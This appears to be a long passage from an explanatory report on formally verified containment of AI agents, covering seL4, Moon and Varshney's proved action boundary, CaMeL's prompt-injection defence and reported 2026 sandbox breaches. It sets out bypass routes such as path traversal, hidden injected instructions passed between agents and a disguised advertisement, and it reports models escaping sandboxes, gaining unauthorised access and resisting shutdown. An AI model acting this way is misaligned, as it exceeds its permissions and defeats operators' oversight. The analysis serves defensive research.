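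*Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (2025) examines 72 changes that developers made to eBPF programs to get them past the verifier. In all 72 cases the original program was safe, but the verifier had rejected it because the verifier's checks were faulty or too conservative. In 27 cases the developers had to break up or simplify a program that exceeded the verifier's internal limits. The developers of BMC, a program that speeds up data retrieval, had to split it into seven parts and restrict the size of the data it could handle.

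These cases show that developers could often get a refused program accepted by rewriting it, though this took work and sometimes reduced what the program could do. The figures do not give a refusal rate, because the sample contains only programs that the verifier had refused. It also leaves out programs whose developers gave up.

A refusal takes more work to resolve when it comes without a useful explanation. In *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections*, Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2026) reproduced 235 refusals and found that 47 per cent returned only a generic error code. A single error message could have as many as nine root causes.

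Loosening the checks would reduce refusals, but it could also let unsafe programs through. *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) warns that logical bugs in the verifier can do the same, and that the verifier's size and frequent changes make it increasingly hard to keep correct. The verifier is part of the trusted base, so every extension that helps it accept more safe programs adds code that must be trusted.

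An eBPF program is small, and its author usually knows why it is safe. Nobody has a comparable argument for a large language model, so a checker that required proof that a model would never harm anyone would currently reject all of them. It could accept a model if it required only a proof about the model's payment routine.

### Haider's five limits

*The Impossibility of AI Containment* (Haider, 2024) argues that five limits together make complete control of a superintelligence impossible. Complete control here means predicting everything the system does and ensuring that it meets safety requirements in every possible situation. Containment does not require such prediction. For example, a bank can cap an agent's payments without predicting any of them.

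One of the five, incomputability, is the argument of Alfonseca and colleagues, so the replies above apply to it. They also answer most of what Haider calls incompleteness. Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that a consistent formal system contains statements it can neither prove nor disprove if it is strong enough for arithmetic and a program can list its axioms. Haider compares these statements to the order "Disobey this order", which no AI can obey. Operators can avoid giving such orders, and a cautious checker can reject a design whose safety cannot be proved.

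Tegmark and Omohundro go further and argue that, because a computer has finitely many states, a safety property without a proof must have a violation. They are right in principle for a single finite machine, because checking all its states would either find a violation or prove that there is none. But that proof could be far too long for anyone to write down, so failing to find one does not show that a violation exists.

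The argument for unverifiability relies on Löb's theorem, which implies that a consistent formal system cannot, in general, prove that everything it proves is true. Haider imagines an AI that acts only on proofs and wants to build a more powerful successor. The first AI cannot prove that all the successor's proofs will be reliable. It doesn't have to if an unchanged checker examines each of the successor's actions, but then the successor can do only what the old checker can verify. People must also still trust that the checker's logic is sound.

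Haider also quotes the view that nobody can verify a system capable of truly unexpected behaviour. A routine that pays out random amounts of up to £100 is a counterexample. Nobody can predict its next payment, but a proof can guarantee that no payment will exceed £100.

An incorrigible AI may resist shutdown or correction. Haider cites a simulation by Carey in which a system could ignore shutdown commands if its reward function gave it too little incentive to obey. Haider also cites Soares and colleagues, who studied an agent that is indifferent to being shut down and would not make even a small sacrifice to ensure that people could also shut down the agents it creates. These failures of particular designs do not amount to an impossibility theorem, but they are good reasons not to rely on an AI's dispositions and to want an off switch that works without its cooperation. Such a switch is useful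 only while the AI cannot disable it or copy itself elsewhere.

The replies are weakest against indeterminacy, Haider's claim that nobody can reduce ethics to a complete set of rules. Haider's example is a self-driving car that must either hit a group of pedestrians or swerve into a barrier and endanger its passengers. Designing the car to be verifiable does not settle which it should do, because a proof needs a specification and people disagree about what to specify. Engineers can avoid the disagreement by proving something narrower, such as that the car never exceeds the speed limit, but a car that obeys the limit can still hit the pedestrians.

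## seL4, an operating-system kernel proved correct

Lampson concluded that anyone who wants to confine a program has to trust the kernel, the core of the operating system. The developers of seL4 set out to replace much of that trust with a proof. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, they finished the proof on 29 July 2009, when they removed the last "sorry", which marks a missing proof in the proof checker Isabelle/HOL.

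### What a kernel does

A kernel runs in the processor's privileged mode, where software can access all memory and every device. Other programs run without that privilege and must request memory and device access through the kernel. To keep programs apart, the kernel writes a page table for each one, listing the memory it may use. If a program tries to read memory outside its table, the processor blocks the attempt. A single mistake in the kernel can therefore let a program read somebody else's password or take control of the whole machine.

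Large kernels contain many mistakes. Heiser (2026), one of seL4's developers, uses a rule of thumb of one to three bugs per 1,000 lines to estimate that mainstream operating systems, with tens of millions of lines, have thousands of faults. seL4 has only about 10,000 to 12,000 lines because it is a microkernel, which leaves file systems, networking, nearly all device drivers and as much else as possible to ordinary programs.

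A program on seL4 can use an object, such as a block of memory or a message channel, only if it holds a capability, which is a token that identifies the object and what the holder may do with it. Suppose a bank runs an AI agent as one program and its payment routine as another. The bank gives the agent a capability to send messages to the routine, but none for the routine's memory or the network card. The agent can then ask for payments but cannot rewrite the payment limit or contact anyone outside. The bank can also revoke the capability at any time. These restrictions depend on the kernel having no mistakes that would let the agent bypass them.

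### From the specification to the C code

*seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) describes the kernel at three levels of detail. The abstract specification (4,900 lines) sets out what each kernel operation does. The executable specification (13,000 lines), which the team generated from a working prototype, sets out how the kernel does it. The third level is the kernel itself, which consists of 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code.

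The scheduler, which chooses the program to run next, shows how the two specifications and the C code differ in detail. In the abstract specification, it may pick any program that is ready to run, or none. In the executable specification, it searches a set of queues from the highest priority to the lowest and takes the first program that is ready. The C code carries out that search with pointers and arrays.

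The proof connects the levels by refinement. A detailed description refines an abstract one if it does only what the abstract one allows. The team first defined when a detailed state of the kernel matches an abstract state. They then showed that whenever two states match and the detailed kernel takes a step, the abstract kernel can take a step that leads to matching states again. So if the states match at the start, they match after every step. The team proved that the C code refines the executable specification and that the executable specification refines the abstract one, so the C code refines the abstract specification. Any statement of Hoare's form P{Q}R proved about the abstract specification therefore also holds for the C code.

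Most of the work went into invariants, which are properties that every kernel operation has to preserve. Klein and colleagues proved more than 150 of them. One is that if an object x refers to an object y, then some path of references leads from y back to x. The kernel relies on this invariant when it deletes an object, because it has to find and remove every reference to that object.

The proof assumes that an ordinary program may change anything it can reach in any way. The result therefore covers all programs, "be they benign, buggy, or malicious", and would cover an AI agent without any assumption about the agent's goals. As long as the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel never crashes, gets stuck in an endless loop or misbehaves because of a malformed request, whatever the programs do.

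Klein and colleagues accept a cynic's possible objection that such a proof shows only that the code has the same bugs as the specification. But they reply that, when both are written in the same notation, the abstract specification is about a third the size of the C code and much easier to reason about.

### What the proof cost

The kernel took 2.2 person-years to design and write. The proof took about 20, with 11 spent on seL4 itself and 9 on reusable tools and libraries. It was 200,000 lines long, or about 23 lines for every line of C. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, estimates that it would fill 3,500 printed pages. Klein and colleagues expected a similar proof for another kernel to take 6 person-years. They compared this favourably with conventional high-security certification, which gives far less assurance and, by an industry rule of thumb, costs $10,000 per line,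 or $87 million for seL4.

Verification scales poorly to larger programs. At 11 person-years for 8,700 lines, verifying an operating system of 20 million lines would take about 25,000 person-years. That estimate is optimistic, because Heiser reports that the effort grows with the square of the specification's size.

The proof uncovered 144 defects in the kernel's C code. Student projects and work on a version for another type of processor had already found 16 others before the team began verifying the code in earnest. In one case, the hardware signalled "no interrupt" with the value 0xFF, and most of the kernel checked for that value, but one line checked for zero. Many of the defects were this simple, yet could crash the kernel or open a security hole.

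Changing the kernel also means changing the proof. When the team added a call that combined several existing ones, they spent a day designing and writing it and less than a person-week verifying it. They later added "reply capabilities", single-use permissions to answer a message. This changed less than 5 per cent of the code but took about a person-year to re-verify, because it broke invariants that other proofs relied on.

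The small kernel also leaves a lot of work to its users. Heiser calls seL4 "the assembly language of OSes" and reports that most successful products came from teams that worked closely with its creators or hired several graduates of their university. He expects newer software frameworks to make that work easier. seL4 already runs in some electric cars made by the Chinese company NIO.

### Proofs about secrets and permissions

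The 2009 proof showed that the kernel behaves as specified, but not that the specification prevents one program's secrets from leaking to another. Suppose one program holds a secret bit and two others are ready to run. The abstract specification allows the scheduler to pick any program, so a kernel satisfies it even if it runs the first of the two when the bit is 1 and the second when it is 0. Those programs can then learn the bit from the order in which they run.

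Klein, Andronick and colleagues, in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, report proofs that seL4 protects integrity and confidentiality. A proof of integrity shows that a program can change only what it has permission to change. A proof of confidentiality has to compare two runs of the system that start in states differing only in information a given program is not allowed to have. It shows that the program observes the same thing in both runs.

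The seL4 team also reports a proof about the compiled program. A computer runs the binary instructions that a compiler produces from C code, and the usual compiler, GCC, has hundreds of thousands of lines and probably some bugs. Instead of verifying GCC, the team built a tool that proves that a particular compiled kernel's instructions do what its C code does. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* lists this proof for processors including 32-bit Arm and 64-bit RISC-V. Where the proof exists, a compiler bug cannot silently undermine the other proofs.

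### The HACMS attacks

America's defence research agency, DARPA, tested whether verified software could keep skilled attackers out of real vehicles. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes the results for a small quadcopter and for Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter large enough to carry two pilots. A team of professional attackers first spent six weeks with the original vehicles, their documents and their source code, and found serious weaknesses in every vehicle. For example, they could connect to the quadcopter in flight, make it ignore its operator, crash the operator's computer and fly the quadcopter themselves.

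In the first phase, researchers rewrote much of the quadcopter's software in a language that rules out common memory errors. They also proved that the quadcopter discards any message that is malformed or lacks the right credentials. The new version had most of the old one's functions, though only about 80 per cent of its satellite waypoint navigation. The attackers again had six weeks and the source code, and this time they could not break in by radio.

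In the second phase, which used seL4, the researchers divided the computer that handles missions and communications into two partitions. One held the verified code, including everything that communicated with the ground. The other ran Linux, a large unverified operating system, with a program that processed camera images. The attackers received administrator rights inside the Linux partition, so they could run any code there. After six weeks they had neither escaped from the partition nor disrupted the vehicles' operation. In one test they attacked from inside the quadcopter during flight and destroyed the camera program, but the quadcopter kept flying normally.

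Neither the tests nor the proof covered every kind of attack. The programme excluded attacks that required physical access and assumed the hardware was correct. An attacker could still jam the operator's radio signal.

The quadcopter survived partly because it didn't need the camera program to fly. If it had steered by that program's output, the attackers could have misdirected it by sending false readings through a channel they were allowed to use. Similarly, the kernel can stop an AI agent in a partition from taking over other programs, but not from misusing the channels its operators have given it.

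In the third phase, researchers added a verified geofence, a monitor that overrides any command that would take the vehicle outside a set area. Malware loaded by a dishonest mechanic, or hidden in a new camera, could not take the helicopter out of that area.

Verification did not make the vehicles noticeably worse to fly. In the second phase, the helicopter's safety pilot noticed no difference in handling. Sending a message between programs took 227 processor cycles on seL4, compared with 206 on a similar unverified kernel.

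### Hardware, boot code and caches

The 2009 proof did not cover the compiler, 600 lines of assembly code, 1,200 lines of start-up code, cache management, or the hardware. Later work removed the need to trust the compiler on some processors. *Resurrecting seL4's WCET Analysis* (Sillitoe, July 2026) still listed unverified start-up code and a simplified model of caches among the limits. The proof also depends on the hardware working as its manual describes, and hardware can fail to do so even when the software has no fault. In an attack called Rowhammer, for example, a program reads the same rows of memory so often that bits in neighbouring rows flip.

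Errors in the assumptions have affected verified versions of seL4. A processor keeps copies of recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache, which the kernel sometimes has to maintain. On some 32-bit Arm processors, a program could request cache maintenance for a block of memory that was no longer in the page table. The kernel didn't check for this, so the processor reported a fault and the whole system crashed. The flaw was in every version before 16.0.0 (seL4 Foundation, *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release*, 2026). It affected verified configurations because the proof assumed that cache operations were correct. To exploit the flaw, a program needed unusually broad permissions, which the two standard toolkits for building seL4 systems do not give to components.

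The same release fixed a more dangerous flaw, which let attackers run their own code with the kernel's full privileges. The flaw was in an unverified configuration for 64-bit x86 processors. For the next release, 17.0.0, developers audited the code that the proofs don't cover. The seL4 Foundation thanked the AI company Anthropic for reporting several of the problems, but its announcement did not explain how Anthropic had found them.

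### Side channels

A correct kernel can still leak information through side channels. Suppose two programs take turns on a processor and share its cache, and the first has a secret bit to send to the second. If the bit is 1, the first program reads enough memory to push the second program's data out of the cache. If the bit is 0, it does nothing. The second program then times a read of its own data, which is slow if the bit is 1 and fast if it is 0. Neither program has accessed the other's memory, so neither has broken a rule that the kernel enforces.

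Information can leak without the first program's cooperation. If a program that encrypts messages reads different parts of memory depending on its secret key, another program on the same machine may be able to work out parts of the key from the cache. An observer with physical access could also use the machine's power consumption or radio emissions, since these vary with the calculation.

seL4's confidentiality proof does not cover timing because, as Heiser explains, the formal description of a processor's instructions deliberately leaves out how long they take. Two runs can look identical in the model and differ in duration on a real machine. Researchers are working on "time protection", in which the operating system would clear or divide up shared hardware so that one program cannot affect another's timing. According to Sison (2026), in *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification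 for seL4*, the verification still faced obstacles in June 2026. Until it is finished, operators who are worried about a leak between two programs can run them on separate machines, which costs more but removes the shared cache.

### Where verified systems fail

Other verified software has also failed mostly in its assumptions. For *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three verified systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of data on several servers and uses a protocol, a set of rules for exchanging messages, to keep the copies consistent. They found 16 bugs, but none in the protocols, which were the hardest part to get right and the main subject of the proofs.

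Eleven of the bugs concerned the layer that connects the verified code to the network and the disk. Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but its servers sent messages by a method that can lose or duplicate them, so a repeated old update could overwrite newer data. Verdi erased its old backup before finishing the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost the data. Code generated from Verdi's verified program also crashed because it ran out of memory, which the proof assumed was unlimited.

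Two bugs were in specifications. The researchers changed seven lines of IronFleet to disable the code that stops a server from carrying out a request twice, and the altered program still passed verification. In a bank, that could mean paying one bill twice. IronFleet's developers replied that they already knew their specification did not cover repeated requests and that they did not consider this a bug.

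The other three bugs were in the verification tools. IronFleet's build tool could report success when the program that searched for proofs had crashed, and so accept unverified software.

Fonseca and colleagues also read a year of bug reports for four unverified systems in practical use and found 12 protocol bugs. The comparison is rough, because those systems had more features and far more users, but it suggests that the proofs eliminated a kind of bug that testing leaves behind. Testing was useful for the other kinds. The researchers' own test programs, aimed at the edges of the verified code, detected 13 of the 16 bugs. Fisher and colleagues describe a similar pattern in CompCert, a verified C compiler. Random tests found bugs in its unverified front end and its hardware model, but its verified middle stages showed none of the errors that the same tests found in those stages of every other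 compiler.

### Keeping the proof up to date

seL4's proof had grown to about 480,000 lines by the time of Fisher and colleagues' account, and Andronick (2022), in *The seL4 Verification Journey*, put it at more than a million. The kernel itself grew only slightly over the same period. Much of the extra proof covers new properties and new types of processor, and seL4's developers warn that not every property holds on every platform.

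In 2026, the company Proofcraft completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors. It also proved that a version of seL4 that can limit how much processor time each program uses is correct on RISC-V processors. Without such a limit, a program could do harm just by keeping the processor busy. The seL4 Foundation reports that work on this version's proofs uncovered some of the faults that developers fixed in release 16.0.0. The proofs still cover only kernels that run on a single processor core, while most modern computers have several.

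AI systems may reduce the work of verification by writing some of the proofs. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) presents a language model that writes a complete proof when given a theorem from seL4 and the surrounding definitions. If Isabelle accepts the proof, developers can use it without trusting the model. The model also explains each step in ordinary language so that a person can repair a proof that fails.

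General-purpose models have struggled with seL4's specialised methods. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) describes a theorem that human experts proved in three steps. Two reasoning models recognised that it came from seL4 but misused one of the project's own proof commands, and neither found a valid proof. The researchers therefore had a model suggest one step at a time. Isabelle carries out each step, and other tools discard steps that lead to a false statement or return the proof to an earlier state.

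*PROMISE* (2026) tests another method on 223 seL4 theorems and counts a theorem as solved only if the whole file containing it still passes Isabelle's checks. The most advanced model tested was GPT-4.1, which newer models had long overtaken by 2026, so the results probably understate what AI systems can now do.

A better proof writer would not by itself have caught the cache flaw, because nobody had asked for a proof about cache operations. But it could make such proofs practical. Klein and colleagues wrote in 2009 that they left out parts of the system because they had limited resources, not because the method could not handle them.

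## A proved boundary around an agent's actions

*Containment Verification*, a workshop paper by Moon and Varshney at the ICML machine-learning conference, proves limits on what an AI agent can do through the channels that a kernel such as seL4 leaves open. The proof covers the agentic framework, the software that turns a language model's output into actions such as opening a file. Because the framework is a conventional program, Moon and Varshney can reason about it much as Hoare reasoned about division, without knowing how the model works.

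### A proof for every possible output

Moon and Varshney wrote the proof in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. They represent the AI as a procedure with no body, specifying only that it returns a value of the type "Action", not how it produces that value. The verifier therefore accepts the proof only if the framework behaves correctly for every possible value. Programmers call this technique "havoc".

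The type "Action" lists the actions an agent can request and the details each one carries, such as the path of a file to read. The agent has no way to request anything else.

The theorem describes each step of the framework with four symbols:

- s is the state before the step, such as which files the agent has read and how many steps it has taken.
- a is the action that the AI returns.
- e is the boundary event, which is what the framework then does to the outside world.
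- s′ is the state after the step.

The policy Π(s, a, e, s′) is true if the step is allowed. When the framework refuses an action, it produces an event with no effect. The AI may therefore ask for anything, because the policy restricts what the framework does.

Like the seL4 team, Moon and Varshney use refinement. They write a short abstract model of the boundary, M, and a more detailed model of the framework, I. They also define which states of M and I match, and which events match. The proof then has four parts:

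1. Every step of M satisfies its policy, Π_M, for every sequence of actions.
2. The starting states of M and I match.
3. If two states match and I responds to an action a with an event, then M can respond to the same a with a matching event, and the new states match too.
4. If M's step in such a pair satisfies Π_M, then I's step satisfies Π_I, the policy for the framework.

For any run of I, no matter what chose the actions, parts 2 and 3 guarantee that M has a run with the same actions that matches it step by step. Every step of M's run satisfies Π_M by part 1, so every step of I's run satisfies Π_I by part 4. The proof doesn't depend on the AI's goals or abilities, because part 1 covers every sequence of actions.

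### Reading files in one folder

Moon and Varshney applied the theorem to PocketFlow, a framework of about 100 lines. Their version has four kinds of action and a policy with three rules. The agent may read files only inside a chosen folder, call only tools on a list, and take only a limited number of steps. For example, the folder could be /work, the tools a search engine and a translator, and the limit 20 steps.

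After three steps, the agent asks to read /work/report.txt. The path begins with /work and the agent has steps left, so the framework opens the file. It then adds the path to its record and raises the step count to four, and all three rules still hold.

The agent then asks to read /home/anna/passwords.txt. This is a legal value of the type "Action", so the proof has to cover it. The framework produces an event with no effect and leaves the record of files unchanged, so the policy holds because nothing was read. Without the programmer's check on the path, the framework would open the file, and Dafny would reject the proof because one possible action breaks the policy.

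Like the bank's £100 limit, the folder rule has a specification gap. The theorem requires only that the path's text begin with the folder's name. The path /work/../home/anna/passwords.txt meets that requirement, but on most systems ".." means "go up one folder", so the path leads to Anna's passwords. Unless other code resolves such paths before the check, the agent could read the file without violating the theorem.

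A policy can also permit a series of steps that together cause harm. Suppose the operators add email to the list of tools. The agent could then read a confidential file in /work and email it to a stranger, and both steps would satisfy all three rules. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) makes the general point that the author of a permission policy must still show that every permitted call preserves what the policy is meant to protect. Moon and Varshney's method could handle this case, because a policy may depend on the state, but someone would have to think of a rule that forbids email once the agent has read a confidential file.

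### Specifications written by a language model

Writing specifications and proofs by hand is slow, as it was for seL4. Moon and Varshney instead had Claude Sonnet 4.6 explore the framework's code and Claude Opus 4.7 write the specification, the models and the proof.

A language model given the code may write a specification that only describes what the code already does. This would be easy to prove but would not rule out anything the code does. Moon and Varshney therefore added an "information barrier". The model writes the safety property from a description of the interface and a template of typical safety rules, without access to the code.

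Each specification then has to pass three checks before the final proof attempt:

- Dafny must be able to read it and find no type errors within 30 seconds.
- The proof must fail when the pipeline removes almost all of its content. If an empty proof succeeds, the specification demands nothing.
- The proof must fail when a language model inserts a plausible mistake into it.

They tested this on two workflows, one that reads files and one that retrieves documents to answer questions. They ran each workflow once with the barrier and once without. Every specification passed the three checks, and Dafny accepted every final proof. Verification took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds for each path through a workflow. Each run used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.

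The seconds measure only how long Dafny takes to check a finished proof, and the token count reflects most of the work. Even so, a few million tokens is very little compared with years of expert labour. The comparison makes the new method look better than it is, because PocketFlow is far smaller than seL4. Moon and Varshney regard larger frameworks, with dozens of kinds of action, as the next test. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, lists this kind of verification among its open research directions and warns that long tasks can produce too many possible states to check.

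### A specification that was partly empty

In the document workflow, the agent may open only documents on an approved list. The template had no field for documents. Its closest equivalent was a record of tool calls and a list of approved tools.

With the barrier, the language model used the tool fields to represent documents. The rule "every tool call is on the approved list" therefore required every opened document to be on the approved list, as intended. Without the barrier, the language model saw that the code kept documents in a separate field. It left the record of tool calls unchanged at every step, so the record stayed empty. The rule was then true only because there were no tool calls, and nothing in the specification restricted documents.

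Both specifications passed all three checks, and Dafny accepted both proofs. But one specification allowed the agent to open any document, and the checks didn't detect this because they tested other parts of the proof. An operator who saw only the results would have believed that both proofs limited the agent to the approved list.

Moon and Varshney report this failure themselves and propose another check to confirm that each safety rule applies to something that can happen. This check would catch a rule that applies to nothing, but not one that applies to the wrong thing. The test included only one workflow that didn't fit the template, so it can't show how often such failures occur.

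### Ways around the boundary

The guarantee holds only if every effect the agent can have on the outside world passes through the action interface, a condition Moon and Varshney call "effect exclusivity". The framework runs as Python code, and if the agent can get any other Python code to open a network connection, the theorem does not apply to that connection. The theorem also does not cover the operating system and hardware, so Moon and Varshney recommend running the framework inside a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits the damage from a bypass.

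There is also a gap between the detailed model and the program that runs. Dafny translates the verified code into Python, so operators have to trust the translator, as well as a small piece of code that converts the AI's text into a value of type "Action". Moon and Varshney tested the resulting program with permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only permitted events, which is useful evidence but not a proof.

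The interface can also be too broad. Suppose the list of tools includes "run a shell command", which executes any instruction a user could type. The theorem still holds because the tool is on the list, but the agent can use it to read Anna's passwords, delete the folder and contact a server abroad. Moon and Varshney acknowledge that the guarantee is then no stronger than the restrictions on the command. This is a serious limit for coding agents, which usually need such a command to build and test software.

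Moon and Varshney argue that the most dangerous failures, such as stealing a model's weights, making irreversible payments or tampering with monitoring, all require an action at the boundary. A narrow interface could prevent an agent from doing these things directly, but the agent could still write a false report that persuades an employee to do them. Moon and Varshney exclude truthfulness, deception and manipulation because the proof depends on the form of an action, not on what its text means. An agent limited to reading files and writing summaries is therefore close to an oracle, with the same influence over its readers.

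Moon and Varshney also claim that the guarantee does not weaken as AI systems become more capable. This is true of the theorem, which already covers every action. But a more capable agent would be better at finding a path such as /work/../home or a bug in Python, and at lying persuasively. The theorem is therefore most useful when the policy is simple enough for people to check thoroughly and the sandbox leaves few other ways out.

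### What CaMeL costs in usefulness

Moon and Varshney did not measure how many tasks an agent can still complete behind their boundary. Researchers have measured this for CaMeL, a strict design (Debenedetti et al., 2025). CaMeL protects agents against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email the agent will read.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to find Bob's email address in a group chat and send him a message. In CaMeL, a "privileged" language model sees only the user's request and writes a short program that reads the chat, extracts the address and sends the message. A "quarantined" language model, which has no tools, reads the chat and returns the address. An interpreter runs the program and labels each value with where it came from and who may read it. A policy uses those labels to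 allow or refuse each tool call.

If an attacker writes "forward all files to Eve" in the chat, the instruction never reaches the model that writes the program, so it cannot add a step to the program. The attacker can still trick the quarantined model into returning Eve's address instead of Bob's. A policy can keep the files from going to Eve by refusing any recipient whose address came from an untrusted source. But Bob's real address came from the same chat, so the policy would refuse the legitimate request too.

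Unlike Moon and Varshney's framework, CaMeL has no formal proof. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) found that CaMeL's interpreter can label a value as trusted even when that value depends on untrusted data. Attempting a proof could expose this kind of fault.

Estimates of how much CaMeL reduces task performance vary widely. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes it as stopping nearly all attacks in AgentDojo, a standard set of test tasks, with comparable task performance. In *SecureClaw* (2026), an adapted version stopped all 629 attacks but completed 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, or about 30 per cent. *AgentSys* (2026) measured a similar completion rate with the small model GPT-4o-mini, less than half of what the same model achieved without CaMeL.

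Part of the difference may come from the policies. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports that with the policy checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack, but its usefulness collapsed. With the checks off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against one model.

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 112 industrial maintenance tasks, with no policies. A coordinating agent delegated work to specialists, and each agent ran CaMeL. Because there were no policies, the results mainly show the disadvantage of having to write the program in advance.

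| Model | Tasks completed without CaMeL | Tasks completed with CaMeL | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 82.1% | 5.4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 67.0% | 21.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% | 64.3% | 16.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9% | 55.4% | 20.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 64.3% | 20.5% | 43.8 |

The average loss was 21.6 points. Peters-Gill and colleagues see a trend towards smaller losses in stronger models, but it is uneven, since Fable 5 lost more than GPT-4.1. Most failures happened because an agent learned something during the task that required a step that wasn't in its program. An ordinary agent can add the step, but CaMeL's planner has already finished the program by then.

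AgentDojo hardly tests this weakness. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan. They built 60 tasks that all require this, such as a purchase where the checkout page tells the agent to log in first, and CaMeL's usefulness fell severely. But the need to replan can explain at most 6 of the 68 tasks that CaMeL failed in *SecureClaw*. Another likely cause is that the planner has to write code for data it has not seen. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a description of each tool's output format before CaMeL performed reasonably.

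### Clicks and teams of agents

A fixed program is harder to write for an agent that operates a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner prepare for many possible screens. Its programs averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches on AgentDojo. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do without protection, the protected version completed 31 at the first attempt and 62 within five. Achieving the second result in practice would require somebody to pick out the successful attempt.

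Policies are also of little use here because a click, like the shell command, can do too many things for a simple rule to cover. The same click can log in, delete a file or open a malicious site, depending on what is on the screen. Foerster and colleagues exploited this with an advertisement that looked like a cookie notice. The agent's program already included a step for dismissing cookie notices, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and went to the attacker's site while still following its program.

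Protection can also fail when several protected agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a team of three agents to send Julie a Slack message summarizing job applications, and hid an instruction in the applicant database to email the data to an outside address. The first two agents correctly treated the text as untrusted data. The coordinator then put the summary into its request to the third agent. Because the third agent trusts requests, it wrote a program that emailed the data to the attacker.

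Their remedy gives each agent two inputs, one for trusted instructions and one for data that its planner cannot see. In a test with 949 attacks per model, the average success rate was 12.9 per cent without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with separate CaMeL agents and zero with the remedy. On the maintenance tasks, the remedy lowered usefulness by another 3.2 points on average. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks even without CaMeL, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger attacks might succeed.

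### Recovering from a refusal

Some newer designs try to recover usefulness by helping the agent correct a refused action. Nikolaou and colleagues check CaMeL's program before it runs. If a path through the program would break a rule, such as by isolating a computer from the network without approval, their tool describes that path to the planner, which can add the missing approval step. The tool treats a loop as if it could run any number of times, so it may still refuse some safe programs.

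*LEANGUARD* (2026) places a checker between an agent and its tools, with a proof in the language Lean that the checker applies its policy correctly. In one example, a shop's agent tries to charge a card that is not on the customer's account before the customer has confirmed the purchase. The checker blocks the call, the agent asks the customer, and the corrected call goes through. Lean can also search for a similar call that the policy allows and return it with a proof, without using the language model.

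## The sandbox breaches of 2026

AI laboratories train and test their most capable models in sandboxes, and in 2026 several of these sandboxes failed. Network rules limit which other machines a sandboxed program can reach, but even a sealed sandbox usually has one connection to the outside, because the model runs on a separate server and has to send commands in and read the results.

Tests of hacking ability put the most strain on these barriers. Testers want to know what a model can do, so they run it without the safeguards that normally block hacking. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that these tests also favour persistence and creativity in working around obstacles, and that testers run them many thousands of times.

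### What the companies disclosed

- In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped an isolated test environment and accessed the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Tightens AI Testing After Rogue Agent Hacking Incidents*.
- On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems from an outside tester's environment that should have had no internet access.
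- On 4 August, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5, which had internet access for a test, had broken the limits on what it was allowed to do there.
- On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training reached the live internet from an environment that should have kept it offline.

Anthropic reports that its three incidents resulted from misconfiguration that left internet access open, so the models did not need to "hack out" of anything. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) also attributes OpenAI's September breach to a configuration error. OpenAI attributed its July breach to a previously unknown software flaw.

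Anthropic was also slow to notice. The earliest incident happened in April and went undetected for about three months, according to a letter from the office of US Representative Casar. Anthropic began reviewing its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own breach.

Anthropic blames its models' behaviour as well as the open connection. The testers had told the models that they had no internet access, so the open connection made the instructions false as well as removing the barrier. When the models later saw evidence that they were on the real internet, they may have explained it away, which Anthropic calls motivated reasoning. They were also willing to take harmful actions to solve the exercise.

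### What a proof would have changed

Neither Anthropic's account nor OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) mentions formal verification. As far as these accounts show, no proof covered the sandboxes that failed, so the breaches are not evidence against verified containers. The breaches do give some idea of which proofs would have helped.

A verified kernel such as seL4 would not have closed a connection that somebody had left open, because it enforces whatever permissions its operators grant. To catch the mistake, the operators would have had to include the network settings in their formal model and prove, for example, that no path led from the sandbox to any machine except the AI model's server. The wrong setting would have made the proof fail before the test began. The operators would still have had to check that the real machines used the settings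 in the formal model.

Formal verification might have prevented the July breach, but only if it had covered the faulty code. The attackers in DARPA's helicopter tests had full control of one partition and still could not get out of it. But a laboratory's sandbox depends on far more software than a small kernel, and verifying all of it would be very expensive.

No container would have prevented the incident at the AI Security Institute, because the model misused access that the testers had deliberately given it. A formally verified boundary around its actions could have helped only if someone had written a rule separating permitted uses of the internet from forbidden ones.

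The breaches also don't show how often sandboxes fail, because that would require a count of the runs in which the sandboxes held. When Anthropic searched its recent internal tests of unreleased models, it found no case of a model breaking out of its sandbox software to reach outside systems. It did find several misconfigurations that models had used, but none had led to a compromise outside the sandbox.

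### The pauses

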